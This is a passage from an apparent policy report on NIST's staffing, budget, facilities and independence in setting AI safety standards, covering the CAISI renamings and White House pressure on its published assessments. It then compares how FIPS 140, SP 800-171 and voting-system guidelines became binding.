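NIST had about 3,400 employees, and Bloomberg Government counted roughly another 3,500 guest researchers, students and postdoctoral researchers. Most of NIST's scientists work on subjects other than AI, so these totals greatly overstate its capacity for AI work.

Elham Tabassi, by then NIST's chief AI adviser, gave a much smaller number in an interview for the Associated Press story *Small Federal Agency Crafts Standards For Making AI Safe, Secure, Trustworthy* (Bajak, 2024). She said there were "more than a dozen people on the team" working on the executive order's task, and that the team was expanding. Anthropic's memo implies about 22 positions in 2023, since 22 more would have doubled the total. The two numbers are compatible if Tabassi was counting a core team and Anthropic was counting every position in AI-related programmes. On either count, fewer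 than one NIST employee in a hundred worked mainly on AI.

In The Messenger's *The Overworked, Underfunded Agency At The Center of Biden's Sweeping AI Plan* (2023), Locascio said NIST had enough money for "a lot of hiring". But in May 2024 she told the House science committee that the cuts had forced NIST to "stop hiring and filling gaps", according to FedScoop's *NIST would 'have to consider' workforce reductions if appropriations cut goes through* (2024). The American Institute of Physics brief *NIST Director Testifies on Budget Challenges* (2024) reports that NIST had also reduced its number of students and postdocs and trimmed some programmes. The programmes on hold included new standards for electric vehicles and for clinical and biological measurements.

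Despite the freeze, the institute added five people to its leadership in April. But Locascio told the committee that NIST was spending only $6 million on the institute, and that it would be "very, very tough" to continue writing guidelines, evaluating models and doing research without more. She was asking for money at the time, so she had reason to stress the shortage, but $6 million is still a small sum for a unit that was supposed to do all three.

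NIST would have needed more than a larger budget to fill its vacancies. In February 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that NIST could plan better for its future workforce, Government Executive reported. It also found that NIST could do more to track whether its special hiring and pay powers were helping it recruit and keep critical staff. NIST would have needed those powers to work well, because it was competing with AI companies for the same few experts.

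### The state of the buildings

NIST's two main campuses, in Gaithersburg, Maryland, and Boulder, Colorado, were in poor condition. In her written testimony in *Examining NIST's Priorities for 2025 and Beyond*, Locascio (2024) cited a National Academies estimate that about 63 per cent of NIST's research facilities failed federal standards for building condition. Tech Policy Press' *NIST Needs an Independent Foundation to Support Its Role in Shaping AI* put the share for its other facilities at 69 per cent.

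Unreliable buildings are a serious problem for NIST because its main product is accurate measurement. AIP, citing the same National Academies study, reported that power failures had destroyed a $6 million electron microscope and that a water leak had ruined another worth $2.5 million. Locascio told Congress that a radiation calibration service in Gaithersburg had stopped because its building could not keep conditions stable.

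The Washington Post reported on these conditions in March 2024, after interviewing more than a dozen current and former employees, Biden administration officials and others. They described black mould, repeated blackouts, floods, unreliable internet and thin staffing, according to a summary by the Daily Caller News Foundation (2024), a news service. One former division chief recalled covering a microscope with a tarpaulin when rain was coming. A former acting director remembered buckets under the leaks and dehumidifiers from a hardware shop.

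Both men had left NIST in 2018, so their memories are evidence of long neglect rather than of the conditions in which staff wrote AI guidance. The White House replied that none of NIST's AI work took place in the facilities the Post described. This seems a fair answer for the 2024 documents, since drafting a risk profile doesn't require a vibration-free laboratory.

That argument is less convincing for the testing NIST hoped to do next. NIST's request for repairs in 2025 included money to modernise its computer networks, and Locascio cited AI's data and computing demands as one reason. Experiments on whether a model helps someone do laboratory biology would also need a working laboratory, though NIST could pay another institution to provide one.

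NIST could not afford the repairs its buildings needed. Frank Lucas, the committee's chairman, cited the National Academies' estimate that fixing existing problems would take $300 million to $400 million a year, plus at least $120 million a year to prevent further deterioration. NIST had $87.8 million for its facilities in fiscal year 2024, of which $54.6 million went to recurring annual costs. That left about $33 million for everything else, from roofs to underground pipes, while the maintenance backlog exceeded $1 billion.

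### How NIST met its deadlines anyway

The best evidence that NIST had enough resources is that it published something for each of its five main tasks by the July 2024 deadline. Tabassi had called this "an almost impossible deadline", but she also pointed out that NIST was not starting from scratch. In May Locascio had told Congress that NIST was on target to meet all the order's deadlines, and the White House had made a similar claim in March.

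NIST did this largely with borrowed people and resources. Locascio told The Messenger that NIST would combine new hires with reassigned staff and volunteers from outside government. Some of the reassigned staff came from teams that applied AI to robotics and materials science. Other agencies and universities could lend experts, and NIST invited AI companies to send theirs. Tabassi had already set up a public working group in June 2023 to help with four sets of guidelines. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation's summary, Amazon was contributing $5 million in computing resources to the institute and Microsoft was offering engineers, which led some people in the field to worry about the companies' influence. NIST itself was spending $6 million on the institute.

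This was a sensible way to produce guidance quickly. NIST has always relied on outside experts, and a document meant for industry is better if people from industry have tried to use it. Andrew Grotto, who used to work on cybersecurity at NIST and the White House, described NIST to The Messenger as "a victim of its own immense success", because finishing one assignment on a small budget encourages others to give it more work.

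But the deadlines are a weak test of NIST's capacity, because Biden had worded some of the tasks loosely and the misuse guidelines were still a draft in July. The gaps that the working group left in the generative AI profile are better evidence, because NIST could have filled them itself if it had had enough staff.

Borrowed staff also have other jobs to return to. Locascio predicted in late 2023 that NIST would finish enough of the AI work within six months for reassigned employees to go back if they wished. Temporary staff might be enough for a one-off document, but a testing programme has to continue for as long as companies keep releasing new models, and the people who run it need to stay long enough to learn from successive evaluations.

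### Job losses in 2025

In February 2025 Axios and Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration was about to dismiss up to 500 NIST employees who were on probation, which usually covers the first year in a federal job. Fortune (2025) described the AI Safety Institute as "effectively done for" and reported that it was so new that most of its staff were on probation.

*US AI Safety Institute will be gutted, Axios reports*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, relays a more exact figure of 497 positions to be cut. These included 74 postdocs and more than half the staff of NIST's programme to support the semiconductor industry. AI was therefore a small part of the plan, but a cut aimed at new employees would hit a new unit like the AI Safety Institute hardest.

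The unit survived as CAISI and was publishing evaluations again by September, so Fortune's prediction was too pessimistic. But NIST as a whole has lost more than 700 jobs since the start of 2025, about a fifth of the 3,400 it had before. That figure doesn't show how many AI specialists left, but the cuts gave CAISI fewer colleagues to borrow, which was how NIST had coped in 2024.

### CAISI's budget in 2026

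Congress raised NIST's total funding to $1,847.1 million in fiscal year 2026, well above any of the three previous years, but earmarked $663.2 million of it for outside projects. The laboratories received $843.9 million. Even before adjusting for inflation, that was less than in 2024 and $46.6 million less than in 2023.

For fiscal year 2027 the administration asked Congress to raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million. Gates and Szakal say the money would pay for testing commercial AI for cyber, chemical and biological threats, studying leading Chinese models, and assessing the state of AI progress. The same request would cut NIST's laboratories by $114.7 million, or nearly 14 per cent, and the House version would cut them slightly more. CAISI could therefore have more than twice the money inside a considerably weaker agency, and it may need the laboratories' help with statistics,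 cybersecurity and biological measurement.

Lawmakers have suggested other amounts. H.R. 9363, a House bill that would also give CAISI legal duties, includes $20 million for it. Representative Jay Obernolte has suggested $100 million. The sum in such a bill is usually only a ceiling, and CAISI could not spend the money until Congress appropriated it.

Accounts put CAISI's present budget at $10 million, $11 million or $15 million a year. The best figure to use is $11 million, because it is NIST's own baseline in the 2026 slides. The $10 million figure matches the maximum that Congress set for the institute in 2024, and people still use it as a round number. The $15 million figure matches no line in either set of slides, though it might include money or staff from elsewhere in NIST.

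Some comparisons put the budget of the UK's institute at about six times CAISI's, and others at about eight times. The comparisons probably use similar British figures but different American ones, since six times $15 million is $90 million and eight times $11 million is $88 million. If Congress granted the full $28 million, CAISI would have less than a third of the UK institute's budget.

### What more money would have bought

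Running a finished test is fairly cheap. Suppose two experts each spent ten minutes grading each of a model's 1,000 answers on the hypothetical Misuse Test A. The grading would take about 333 hours, or about eight weeks of full-time work for one person. Three graders could handle 15 models in a year, and NIST could have afforded this on $10 million.

Most of the cost would come earlier, in finding out whether a low score means that a model is safe. NIST might have to run weeks-long uplift studies, repeat them with different graders and laboratories to see whether the results held, and write new questions as models improved. The $40.1 million that NIST wanted for the institute in 2025 could have paid for a good deal of this work, although nobody could be sure that the research would settle the question.

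Extra staff could also have done more ordinary work: filling the gaps in the generative AI profile, writing the technical instructions that companies requested for NIST AI 800-1, and taking part in more private standards committees. These tasks mainly require skilled people with enough time.

More money could also have helped NIST measure the effects of different limits on dangerous answers. But it would not have given NIST the power to impose a limit, or to test an unreleased model without the developer's consent.

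## How independent was NIST of AI companies and the White House?

NIST depended on AI companies for expertise and access to their models, and on the executive branch for its orders, its leaders and, as became clear in 2026, its freedom to publish. Early critics worried mainly about the influence of companies and a small circle of AI safety researchers. By late 2026 the White House was the bigger threat to NIST's independence. Officials had told CAISI to pause its public assessments of AI models, the unit had lost two directors in three months, and some of its officials were reportedly answering to the White House.

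Independence matters most when a legislature makes a document compulsory. A company can ignore bad advice, but if a law required every developer to pass Misuse Test A, whoever chose the test's 200 requests would influence which models reached the market. An engineer on loan from a developer could favour requests that her employer's model already refuses. A White House official could privately ask NIST to raise the limit from 4 usable answers to 40 just before a favoured company's release. Outsiders might notice the engineer's bias because NIST publishes drafts for comment, but they might never learn of the official's request.

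Congress gave NIST little protection from White House pressure. The president appoints its director, subject to Senate confirmation. CAISI has even less protection because it has no statute of its own.

### The AI Safety Institute Consortium

The Commerce Department launched the AI Safety Institute Consortium on 8 February 2024 with more than 200 members. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, along with universities, civil society groups, and state and local governments. NIST had invited applications the previous November, asking each organisation what it could contribute, such as expertise, data, models or computing infrastructure. Members then joined working groups on subjects including red-teaming, testing models' capabilities and managing the risks of generative AI.

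Most members signed a cooperative research and development agreement, a standard contract between a federal laboratory and an outside partner. It lets NIST accept a partner's staff time and equipment and offer its own, but NIST cannot pay the partner. The law behind these agreements protects a partner's trade secrets and lets an agency withhold some joint results for up to five years. Companies are therefore more willing to share what they know, but outsiders have more trouble tracing what each company contributed.

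Members of the consortium advised NIST but did not vote on its documents, so the companies had no formal control over the text. Because the consortium was not a voluntary consensus standards body of the kind OMB describes, OMB's requirements for balance and a right of appeal did not apply to it. A large developer could assign several specialists to the working groups, while a civil liberties group might have one person covering all of technology policy.

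NIST argues that open consultation produces better standards. In 2024 few people outside the AI companies had red-teamed a frontier model, so a guide written without the companies would probably have been worse. Publishing drafts also lets everyone else check the results. For instance, anyone could compare the two drafts of NIST AI 800-1 and see that in the second, NIST no longer told developers to rely on independent outside experts for red-teaming.

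Readers could not tell why the institute had made that change or whose comments had persuaded it. A regulator issuing a binding rule generally has to respond to the significant comments it receives. NIST could have done the same voluntarily, and it would have had good reason to if it expected legislatures to copy its text.

Consultation also did not change the institute's dependence on companies for access to their models. A company that disliked the institute's findings could decline to share its next model, so the testers had a motive to avoid offending the companies, even if they never acted on it.

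### Outside researchers and a disputed appointment

Some early criticism concerned AI safety researchers rather than companies. On 14 December 2023, six leaders of the House science committee, from both parties, wrote to Locascio about the institute's plans to fund research by outside organisations. They complained that NIST had not explained how it would choose its partners, and they wanted it to apply the same scientific standards as other federal research programmes. They also said that findings in AI safety research were often self-referential and insufficiently scrutinised by outsiders.

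Press reports linked the letter to a planned partnership with the RAND Corporation, a research institute that had received large grants for AI work from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned about catastrophic risks from AI. A NIST spokesperson said the agency was considering a competitive process and had made no decisions. A competition would have addressed the complaint about secrecy, but NIST would still have had to choose largely from groups backed by the small number of funders that supported much of the research on extreme risks from AI in 2023.

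In March 2024 VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported that some NIST staff were threatening to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano to a senior post at the institute. Christiano had worked at OpenAI, where he helped develop a widely used method of training models on human feedback, and then founded a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI under control. The staff reportedly feared that his ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people give priority to catastrophic risks from AI, would damage the institute's objectivity. They also thought the Commerce Department had rushed the appointment.

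The report relied on anonymous sources and did not establish how many people shared their view. Commerce appointed Christiano head of AI safety in April, citing his technical record. The complaint raised a real issue, since someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe may choose different tests from someone who doesn't. But almost anyone qualified to test frontier models would have come from an AI company or a nonprofit close to the field. Christiano still held the post in summer 2026, when Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* credited the unit with some of the strongest technical talent in Washington.

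### The Dual_EC_DRBG case

NIST had already learned the risk of relying on a partner with more expertise. In 2006 it published a standard for random-number generators, which supply the unpredictable numbers software uses to make encryption keys. One of the standard's four generators, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American communications and intercepts foreign ones.

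The generator used two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. Multiplying such a point by a whole number is easy, but working backwards from the result to the number is practically impossible. The generator also kept a secret number, s, called its state. It worked like this:

1. Multiply Q by s, take the x-coordinate of the resulting point, drop 16 bits and output the rest.
2. Multiply P by s and take the x-coordinate of that point as the next state.
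3. Repeat with the new state.

Suppose somebody knows a number d for which P = dQ. He sees one output and tries all 65,536 possible values of the missing 16 bits, which gives him a list of points that must include sQ. He multiplies each point by d. Since d × sQ = s × dQ = sP, one of his answers reveals the generator's next state. He can use the next output to identify the right one, and then predict every number the generator produces afterward.

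The NSA had supplied the points P and Q, and whoever chose them could have chosen d first. The standard did not explain where the points came from. Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, described this possible back door at a conference in August 2007. NIST had included an optional way for users to generate their own points, and it left the random number generator in the standard for another six years.

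In September 2013 newspapers reported that the NSA had deliberately weakened an encryption standard, citing documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden. NIST said it would not knowingly weaken a standard. It advised people to stop using Dual_EC_DRBG, reopened the standard for comment, and withdrew the generator in April 2014. Nobody has publicly proved that the NSA holds d, but the possibility that it does made the generator worthless.

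In July 2014, outside experts who had reviewed the affair for NIST's advisory committee told NIST to hire more cryptographers and to make sure it could assess the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. In 2016 NIST adopted a formal process for cryptographic standards, with commitments to transparency, balance and integrity. It has since chosen new encryption methods through an open international competition, in which researchers spent years trying to break one another's proposals. These reforms made NIST less dependent on the NSA, but it must still consult the agency on standards for federal systems.

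Public comment was not enough to make NIST act on Dual_EC_DRBG, because outsiders had found and announced the weakness and NIST still did nothing until the leak. It also needed staff with the knowledge and standing to overrule a powerful partner. In 2024, NIST's core AI team had little more than a dozen people and would have struggled to overrule a developer that called a proposed test misleading. Outsiders could also help less than they did with Dual_EC_DRBG, whose mathematics was published, because they could not examine a closed model unless its developer gave them access.

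### From AISI to CAISI to CAISSI

The executive branch can change the name and mission of NIST's AI safety unit without legislation. In its strategy of May 2024, the AI Safety Institute set out to advance the science of AI safety, spread good safety practices and support other organisations doing the same. A year later, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that the planned change would leave the institute's responsibilities largely the same. On 3 June 2025, however, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which dropped "safety" from the name.

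In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security". The mission statement in the same announcement is less hostile to testing than his complaint suggests. CAISI was to evaluate AI capabilities that might threaten national security, concentrating on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also develop guidelines for measuring and improving security, and help industry write voluntary standards. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission".

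Carson was right about much of the testing. But other parts of CAISI's mission fit badly with writing standards that American developers would have to meet. CAISI was to be industry's main point of contact in the government, to represent American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, and to help secure American dominance of international AI standards. A unit with these duties might hesitate to publish a strict test that a foreign regulator could impose on American companies.

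The White House also set more of CAISI's work. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* counts seventeen separate tasks for the center in the AI Action Plan of July 2025. They covered security research, evaluations, measurement science and voluntary standards, so some could support a frontier standard.

The second renaming changed very little. Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", and RadarOnline's *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'* (2026), a tabloid report, describes an executive order directing agencies to use his term. By mid-October 2026 the unit was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The mission in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* matches the 2025 version almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".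 The only other noticeable change is that "NIST staff" replaces references to the Information Technology Laboratory, possibly because of NIST's reorganisation.

### Two directors in three months

In April 2026 Commerce chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead CAISI, but he left after four days. The department told Mitchell, for *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026), that it had decided to move in a different direction. Mitchell reports that while Burns was still going through the hiring process, the department selected Chris Fall, who had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science in Trump's first term. According to a Washington Post account relayed by MeriTalk, Burns was asked to resign after the White House realised that he had worked for Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the Pentagon.

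If the Post's account is right, the White House removed Burns as head of a scientific unit because of a quarrel with one of the companies the unit tests. Future directors would have reason to fear that they could lose their jobs over a finding favourable to a company in a dispute with the White House. It is reasonable to object to putting someone who has just left Anthropic in charge of testing its models, but Commerce could have addressed that concern by keeping Burns out of decisions about Anthropic and saying so publicly.

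In May Fall still described CAISI's work as "independent, rigorous measurement science", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). He resigned in July, three months after taking over. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the appointment had always been temporary, but the department's April announcement, as Mitchell quotes it, called Fall "the next Director" and mentioned no time limit. Arvind Raman, who had been NIST's director for three weeks, also became CAISI's acting head. Commerce expected to name a permanent director within weeks but had not done so by early November.

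### The halt to published assessments

On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its reviews of AI models while the government carried out Trump's June order on early access to powerful models. Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials responsible. CAISI would keep evaluating models and sharing its findings inside the government. According to Transformer, in May Commerce had removed without explanation a section of its website about CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

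Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected in a letter of 26 June to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Budd supported a larger role for the NSA, which the June order had involved in classified testing of models' cyber abilities, but wanted CAISI to work alongside it and publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI had used its reports on Chinese models to warn American businesses about security flaws.

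Some secrecy is justified, because a detailed report on how a model helped testers break into a system could also help criminals. CAISI could still have published its methods and overall scores. A test that nobody outside government can examine is a poor basis for a law, because companies cannot prepare for it and independent scientists cannot tell whether it works.

Despite the pause, CAISI released an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on 17 July, and it published another that month with its British counterpart on the Chinese model Kimi K3. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) compares the model's abilities with those of American models, gives margins of error and refers readers to appendices on the methods. But if CAISI may publish only on foreign models, it can't build a public record on the American developers that a US law would mainly affect.

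Even CAISI's reports on Chinese models may now leave out findings on propaganda and censorship, which the AI Action Plan had told it to study and publish "as appropriate". In August the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna asked Lutnick why CAISI had stopped publishing these findings. Khanna (2026) relied on press reports, but the claim is consistent with the GLM-5.2 assessment, whose list of key findings mentions neither subject.

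Delays had begun well before the June pause. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that the unit tested DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, within a week, but that the results then stayed inside the Commerce Department for months because its leaders could not decide what to do with them.

### Moving closer to the White House

On 12 October 2026 the news site The Information reported a plan to move three of CAISI's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. According to CNA's summary of the report, Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the unit six months earlier, around the time of Burns's removal. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with Commerce. Trump had also just put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of coordinating AI work across the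 government, so the unit had one more senior official to satisfy.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, published on 8 November. The story also reports that the unit had stopped publishing its research. Critics feared that the White House might alter or suppress findings to please the AI industry. The story gives no example of an altered finding, but an outsider would have little chance of discovering one when reporting is informal and the research is unpublished.

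Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research and advocacy group, also warned the agency that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter, which favours secrecy and leaves less room for consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

Others think CAISI could gain prominence and money from being closer to the president. They have a point, because it had little influence at a distance from the White House. CAISI seems to have tested one of two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, days before the government restricted both in 2026. Yet according to Transformer, its evaluations had little effect on the decision, which came out of a struggle among presidential advisers and business leaders. Including a scientist in those discussions might have improved the decision. The unit could also use White House support in budget negotiations, since about a third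 of its 2026 funding, which Transformer puts at $15 million, came from a government technology loan.

A testing body can be close to the government and still do useful public work, as the UK institute does. Its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, but the institute publishes extensively, and AI companies credit it in their safety documents with finding several vulnerabilities in recent models. Transformer found no similar credit for CAISI in the documents it checked.

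But while advice on a particular model can be useful in private and can change overnight, a standard has to be public and stable, because developers and assessors need to know the test in advance and trust that nobody will change the pass mark for one company. Congress could protect NIST's work on standards by giving the unit a statutory duty to publish its methods and results, except for dangerous details, and by requiring a public explanation whenever an official blocks a report. NIST's scientists could then advise the White House and still publish their findings without its permission.

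## How has NIST guidance become binding in other fields?

Other bodies have turned texts that NIST wrote, or helped to write, into binding rules for encryption products, defence contractors and voting machines. In each case, somebody other than NIST could legally refuse a sale or a contract, and somebody could check whether a company complied. These arrangements took years to build, and the checking was often slow or unreliable. In 2024 frontier AI did not fully meet any of the conditions that made these arrangements work, though it came closer to meeting them for protecting models from theft than for testing what models can do.

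| | Encryption products | Defence contractors | Voting machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | FIPS 140 | NIST SP 800-171 | Voluntary Voting System Guidelines |
| Who writes it | NIST, now largely from international standards | NIST | A committee that NIST's director chairs, for the Election Assistance Commission |
| Who tests | Accredited private laboratories | The contractor, and more recently outside assessors | Accredited private laboratories |
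| Who enforces | Federal agencies, as buyers | The Department of Defense, as buyer | State governments |
| Source of legal force | Federal statute | Contract clauses and a federal regulation | State law |
| Time taken | 18 years between the second and third versions | About ten years from publication to certification in contracts | More than six years from the federal statute to the first certificate |

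### Encryption products

A cryptographic module is the hardware or software that encrypts data, such as the chip in a smart card. The US government's security requirements for these modules are in FIPS 140, one of its Federal Information Processing Standards.

NIST cannot make such a standard binding on its own. Under its own statute, it submits a proposed standard to the Secretary of Commerce and recommends how far it should be binding. The Secretary then has six months to decide whether to issue it. A separate statute, in the *Public Buildings, Property, and Works* title of the U.S. Code, requires the Secretary to make minimum security standards "compulsory and binding" on federal information systems, including those that contractors run for agencies. National security systems follow other rules, and the president may reject or change a standard. Until 2002, the Secretary could also waive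 a standard that would harm an agency's mission or cost it too much, but the current statute doesn't allow this.

As with the AI RMF, Congress does not let NIST require specific products in these standards, but the standards have still become binding.

If an agency has to encrypt its data and uses a module without a FIPS 140 certificate, NIST regards the data as "unprotected plaintext". A company without a certificate therefore has little to offer that agency, however good its encryption is. FIPS 140 imposes no duty on a company that sells only to private customers.

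A company gets a certificate as follows:

1. It pays an independent laboratory to test its module. A NIST accreditation programme has already checked that the laboratory is competent.
2. The laboratory tests the module against published requirements and sends the evidence to the Cryptographic Module Validation Program, which NIST runs with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security.
3. The programme reviews the evidence and issues a numbered certificate, normally valid for five years.
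4. A buyer looks up the number and checks that the certificate covers the version on offer.

If someone later reports a specific technical failure, the laboratory and the programme investigate. They can remove the certificate from the active list, and NIST can examine how the laboratory missed the problem. A company may call its product "compliant" without any independent test, but that only means the company believes the product meets the requirements.

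A certificate covers less than a buyer might assume. The laboratory does not check whether a larger product uses the validated module properly, or whether the methods NIST has approved are sound. A module that ran Dual_EC_DRBG as specified would have complied with NIST's standard until NIST removed the generator from it.

### Slow revision and long queues

NIST published the first version, FIPS 140-1, in 1994, after a working group from government and industry drafted it. The standard had four levels of security in each of 11 areas, so a buyer could ask for more protection for a million-dollar transfer than for routine office records. NIST published the second version in 2001 and reviewed it after five years, but there was no consensus on how to proceed until 2012, when international standards bodies revised their own version, according to a Federal Register notice (2019).

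In 2015 NIST asked whether it should adopt the international text. Only 17 organisations and individuals replied, and 11 of them supported a revised standard. Seven of the 17 worried that researchers and small organisations would have to pay for the international text, whereas FIPS 140-2 was free. The Secretary approved FIPS 140-3 in March 2019, and testing began 18 months later.

The third version makes the international requirements binding through incorporation by reference, which gives an existing document legal force by naming it. One commenter feared that this would commit the United States to whatever the international bodies wrote next. NIST responded by naming a particular edition and keeping the freedom to replace it. A legislature that wanted to enforce a NIST document on AI would also have to choose between naming one edition and accepting future editions automatically. Naming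 one edition gives companies a stable rule but can leave them following an old version.

Even with a settled standard, NIST has struggled to validate products quickly. NIST (2023) said that demand for new technology, fixes and patches had "outpaced NIST's validation model". Reviewers had to read hundreds of pages of documents that computers could not easily search. Corsec, a consultancy that monitored the waiting times, reported in *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue* that the wait for FIPS 140-3 rose from 620 days in December to 728 days the following May.

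To shorten the queue, the programme began issuing interim certificates in June 2024. These lasted two years instead of five and followed a less rigorous review, according to *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation* (2024) by atsec, a testing laboratory. So NIST gave up some of the assurance that a certificate is supposed to provide in exchange for speed.

In early 2026 a NIST official said that the validation backlog had fallen from nearly two years in 2020 to about six months, despite recent staff losses (CyberScoop, *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities*, 2026). But the latest 30 validations had taken an average of 348 days. NIST hopes to reduce this to days, and *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (Celi, Calis and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of software that submits test evidence in a standard format.

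Delay can also make products less safe. A security patch may change a module enough that the laboratory's tests no longer cover it. An agency must then choose between installing the patch and keeping a valid certificate, a problem that NIST acknowledges.

### Defence contractors

NIST Special Publication 800-171 covers how to protect sensitive but unclassified government information, such as the drawings for an aircraft part. NIST published it in June 2015 for companies and other organisations outside the federal government. The Department of Defense made it binding by writing it into a standard contract clause, so a company that signs the contract must comply. Contractors had until the end of 2017 to do so.

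For the first few years the department relied mainly on contractors' promises. In June 2020 it issued a revised method for scoring compliance that let contractors assess themselves (DoD, 2020). It then required them to file their scores in a government database. It has used the same approach with grants. Under *NIST Requirement Notice*, recipients need at least a basic assessment no more than three years old.

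The department has since added outside assessment through its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). The regulation took effect in December 2024, and in November 2025 the department began phasing the requirement into contracts over three years. Some contractors may still assess themselves, while others need a certificate.

NIST wrote the security requirements for controlled unclassified information (CUI) and also publishes procedures for checking them, most recently in *Assessing CUI Security Requirements* (2024). The Defense Department decided how much each failure should count and what score a contractor needs. NIST's text therefore became enforceable without NIST having to set a pass mark, a division of labour that is useful for thinking about AI.

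### Scoring a contractor

Revision 2 of SP 800-171 has 110 requirements. Under the rules in eCFR's *CMMC Scoring Methodology*, a contractor starts with 110 points and loses points for each requirement it fails:

- 5 points if the failure could lead to serious exploitation of the network or theft of the information
- 3 points if its effect would be specific and confined
- 1 point if its effect would be limited or indirect

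Two requirements allow partial credit. One is multi-factor authentication, which asks users for a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. The other is encryption, for which a contractor loses 5 points if it has none but only 3 if it has working encryption that is not FIPS-validated. The department has thus brought FIPS 140 into private companies' own networks.

Suppose a company that makes aircraft parts fails 15 of the 110 requirements:

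| Failure | Points lost |
|---|---|
| It does not scan its systems for vulnerabilities | 5 |
| It has no working procedure for security incidents | 5 |
| Employees have more access than their jobs require | 3 |
| Only remote and privileged users need multi-factor authentication | 3 |
| Its encryption is not FIPS-validated | 3 |
| It fails ten requirements worth 1 point each | 10 |
| Total | 29 |

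The company's score is 110 − 29 = 81. A competitor that also fails 15 requirements, but only ones worth a single point, scores 95. A company must eventually meet every requirement to get a Level 2 certificate, the standard level for this kind of information. It can get a temporary certificate with at least 88 points if the remaining gaps are minor, but must then close them within 180 days. The first company's score is too low for a temporary certificate, but its competitor might qualify.

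Scores can fall as low as −203. The rules contain 44 requirements worth up to 5 points, 14 worth 3 and 51 worth 1, so a company that met none of them would lose 313 points from a starting score of 110. The one remaining requirement is a written security plan, and an assessor cannot complete the assessment without it.

An assessor marks each requirement as met, not met or not applicable. To mark it as met, the assessor needs evidence for every part of it, and draft policies do not count. This still takes some judgment, because a requirement with a temporary deficiency counts as met if the contractor is dealing with the deficiency properly and can show progress. But two assessors examining the same network should agree much more often than two people applying Measure 2.6 of the AI RMF, because the department does not let each contractor choose its own risk tolerance.

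### False scores and old requirements

A contractor that scores itself has a reason to be generous, since contracting officers can see the score. Secureframe, which sells compliance software, warns in its *DoD Assessment Methodology* that misreported scores lead to cases under the False Claims Act, a federal law against knowingly making false claims for government money.

A contractor's reported score can be far from its actual one. MORSECORP reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its score was −142, but the company did not correct the figure until June 2023. In March 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle claims under the False Claims Act.

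The False Claims Act lets the government punish a contractor that lies, but only after someone discovers the lie. By then the contractor may have held sensitive information on a badly protected network for years. Outside assessment is meant to find such problems earlier, though it requires enough qualified assessors to examine the companies that need certificates.

Revision has been a problem here too. NIST published Revision 3 of SP 800-171 in May 2024, but the department kept Revision 2 in force, and its current contract text names Revision 2, according to SaltyCloud's *NIST 800-171 Assessment* (2026). Keeping Revision 2 was reasonable while contractors and assessors were preparing for certification, and it means that NIST cannot change contractors' duties simply by editing its publication. But it also leaves contractors under requirements that NIST has replaced.

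### Voting machines

NIST began working on voting machines in 1975, when it was still the National Bureau of Standards. Officials had reported problems with computers that counted votes, and a study by the bureau recommended federal guidelines. The Federal Election Commission issued the first ones in 1990, and in 1994 an association of state election directors began testing machines against them. Shanton (2023) traces this history for the Congressional Research Service in *Federal Standards and Guidelines for Voting Systems*.

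Congress replaced the arrangement after the presidential election of 2000, when officials in Florida could not agree on how to read partly punched ballot cards. In the Help America Vote Act of 2002, it created the Election Assistance Commission and divided the work among several bodies:

- A committee of 15, which NIST's director chairs, helps to draft the Voluntary Voting System Guidelines, with technical support from NIST.
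- The commission takes public comments and adopts the text if at least three of its four commissioners agree.
- NIST assesses private laboratories and recommends them for accreditation, and the commissioners vote on each one.
- An accredited laboratory tests a manufacturer's machine.
- The commission grants the certificate, and can withdraw it.

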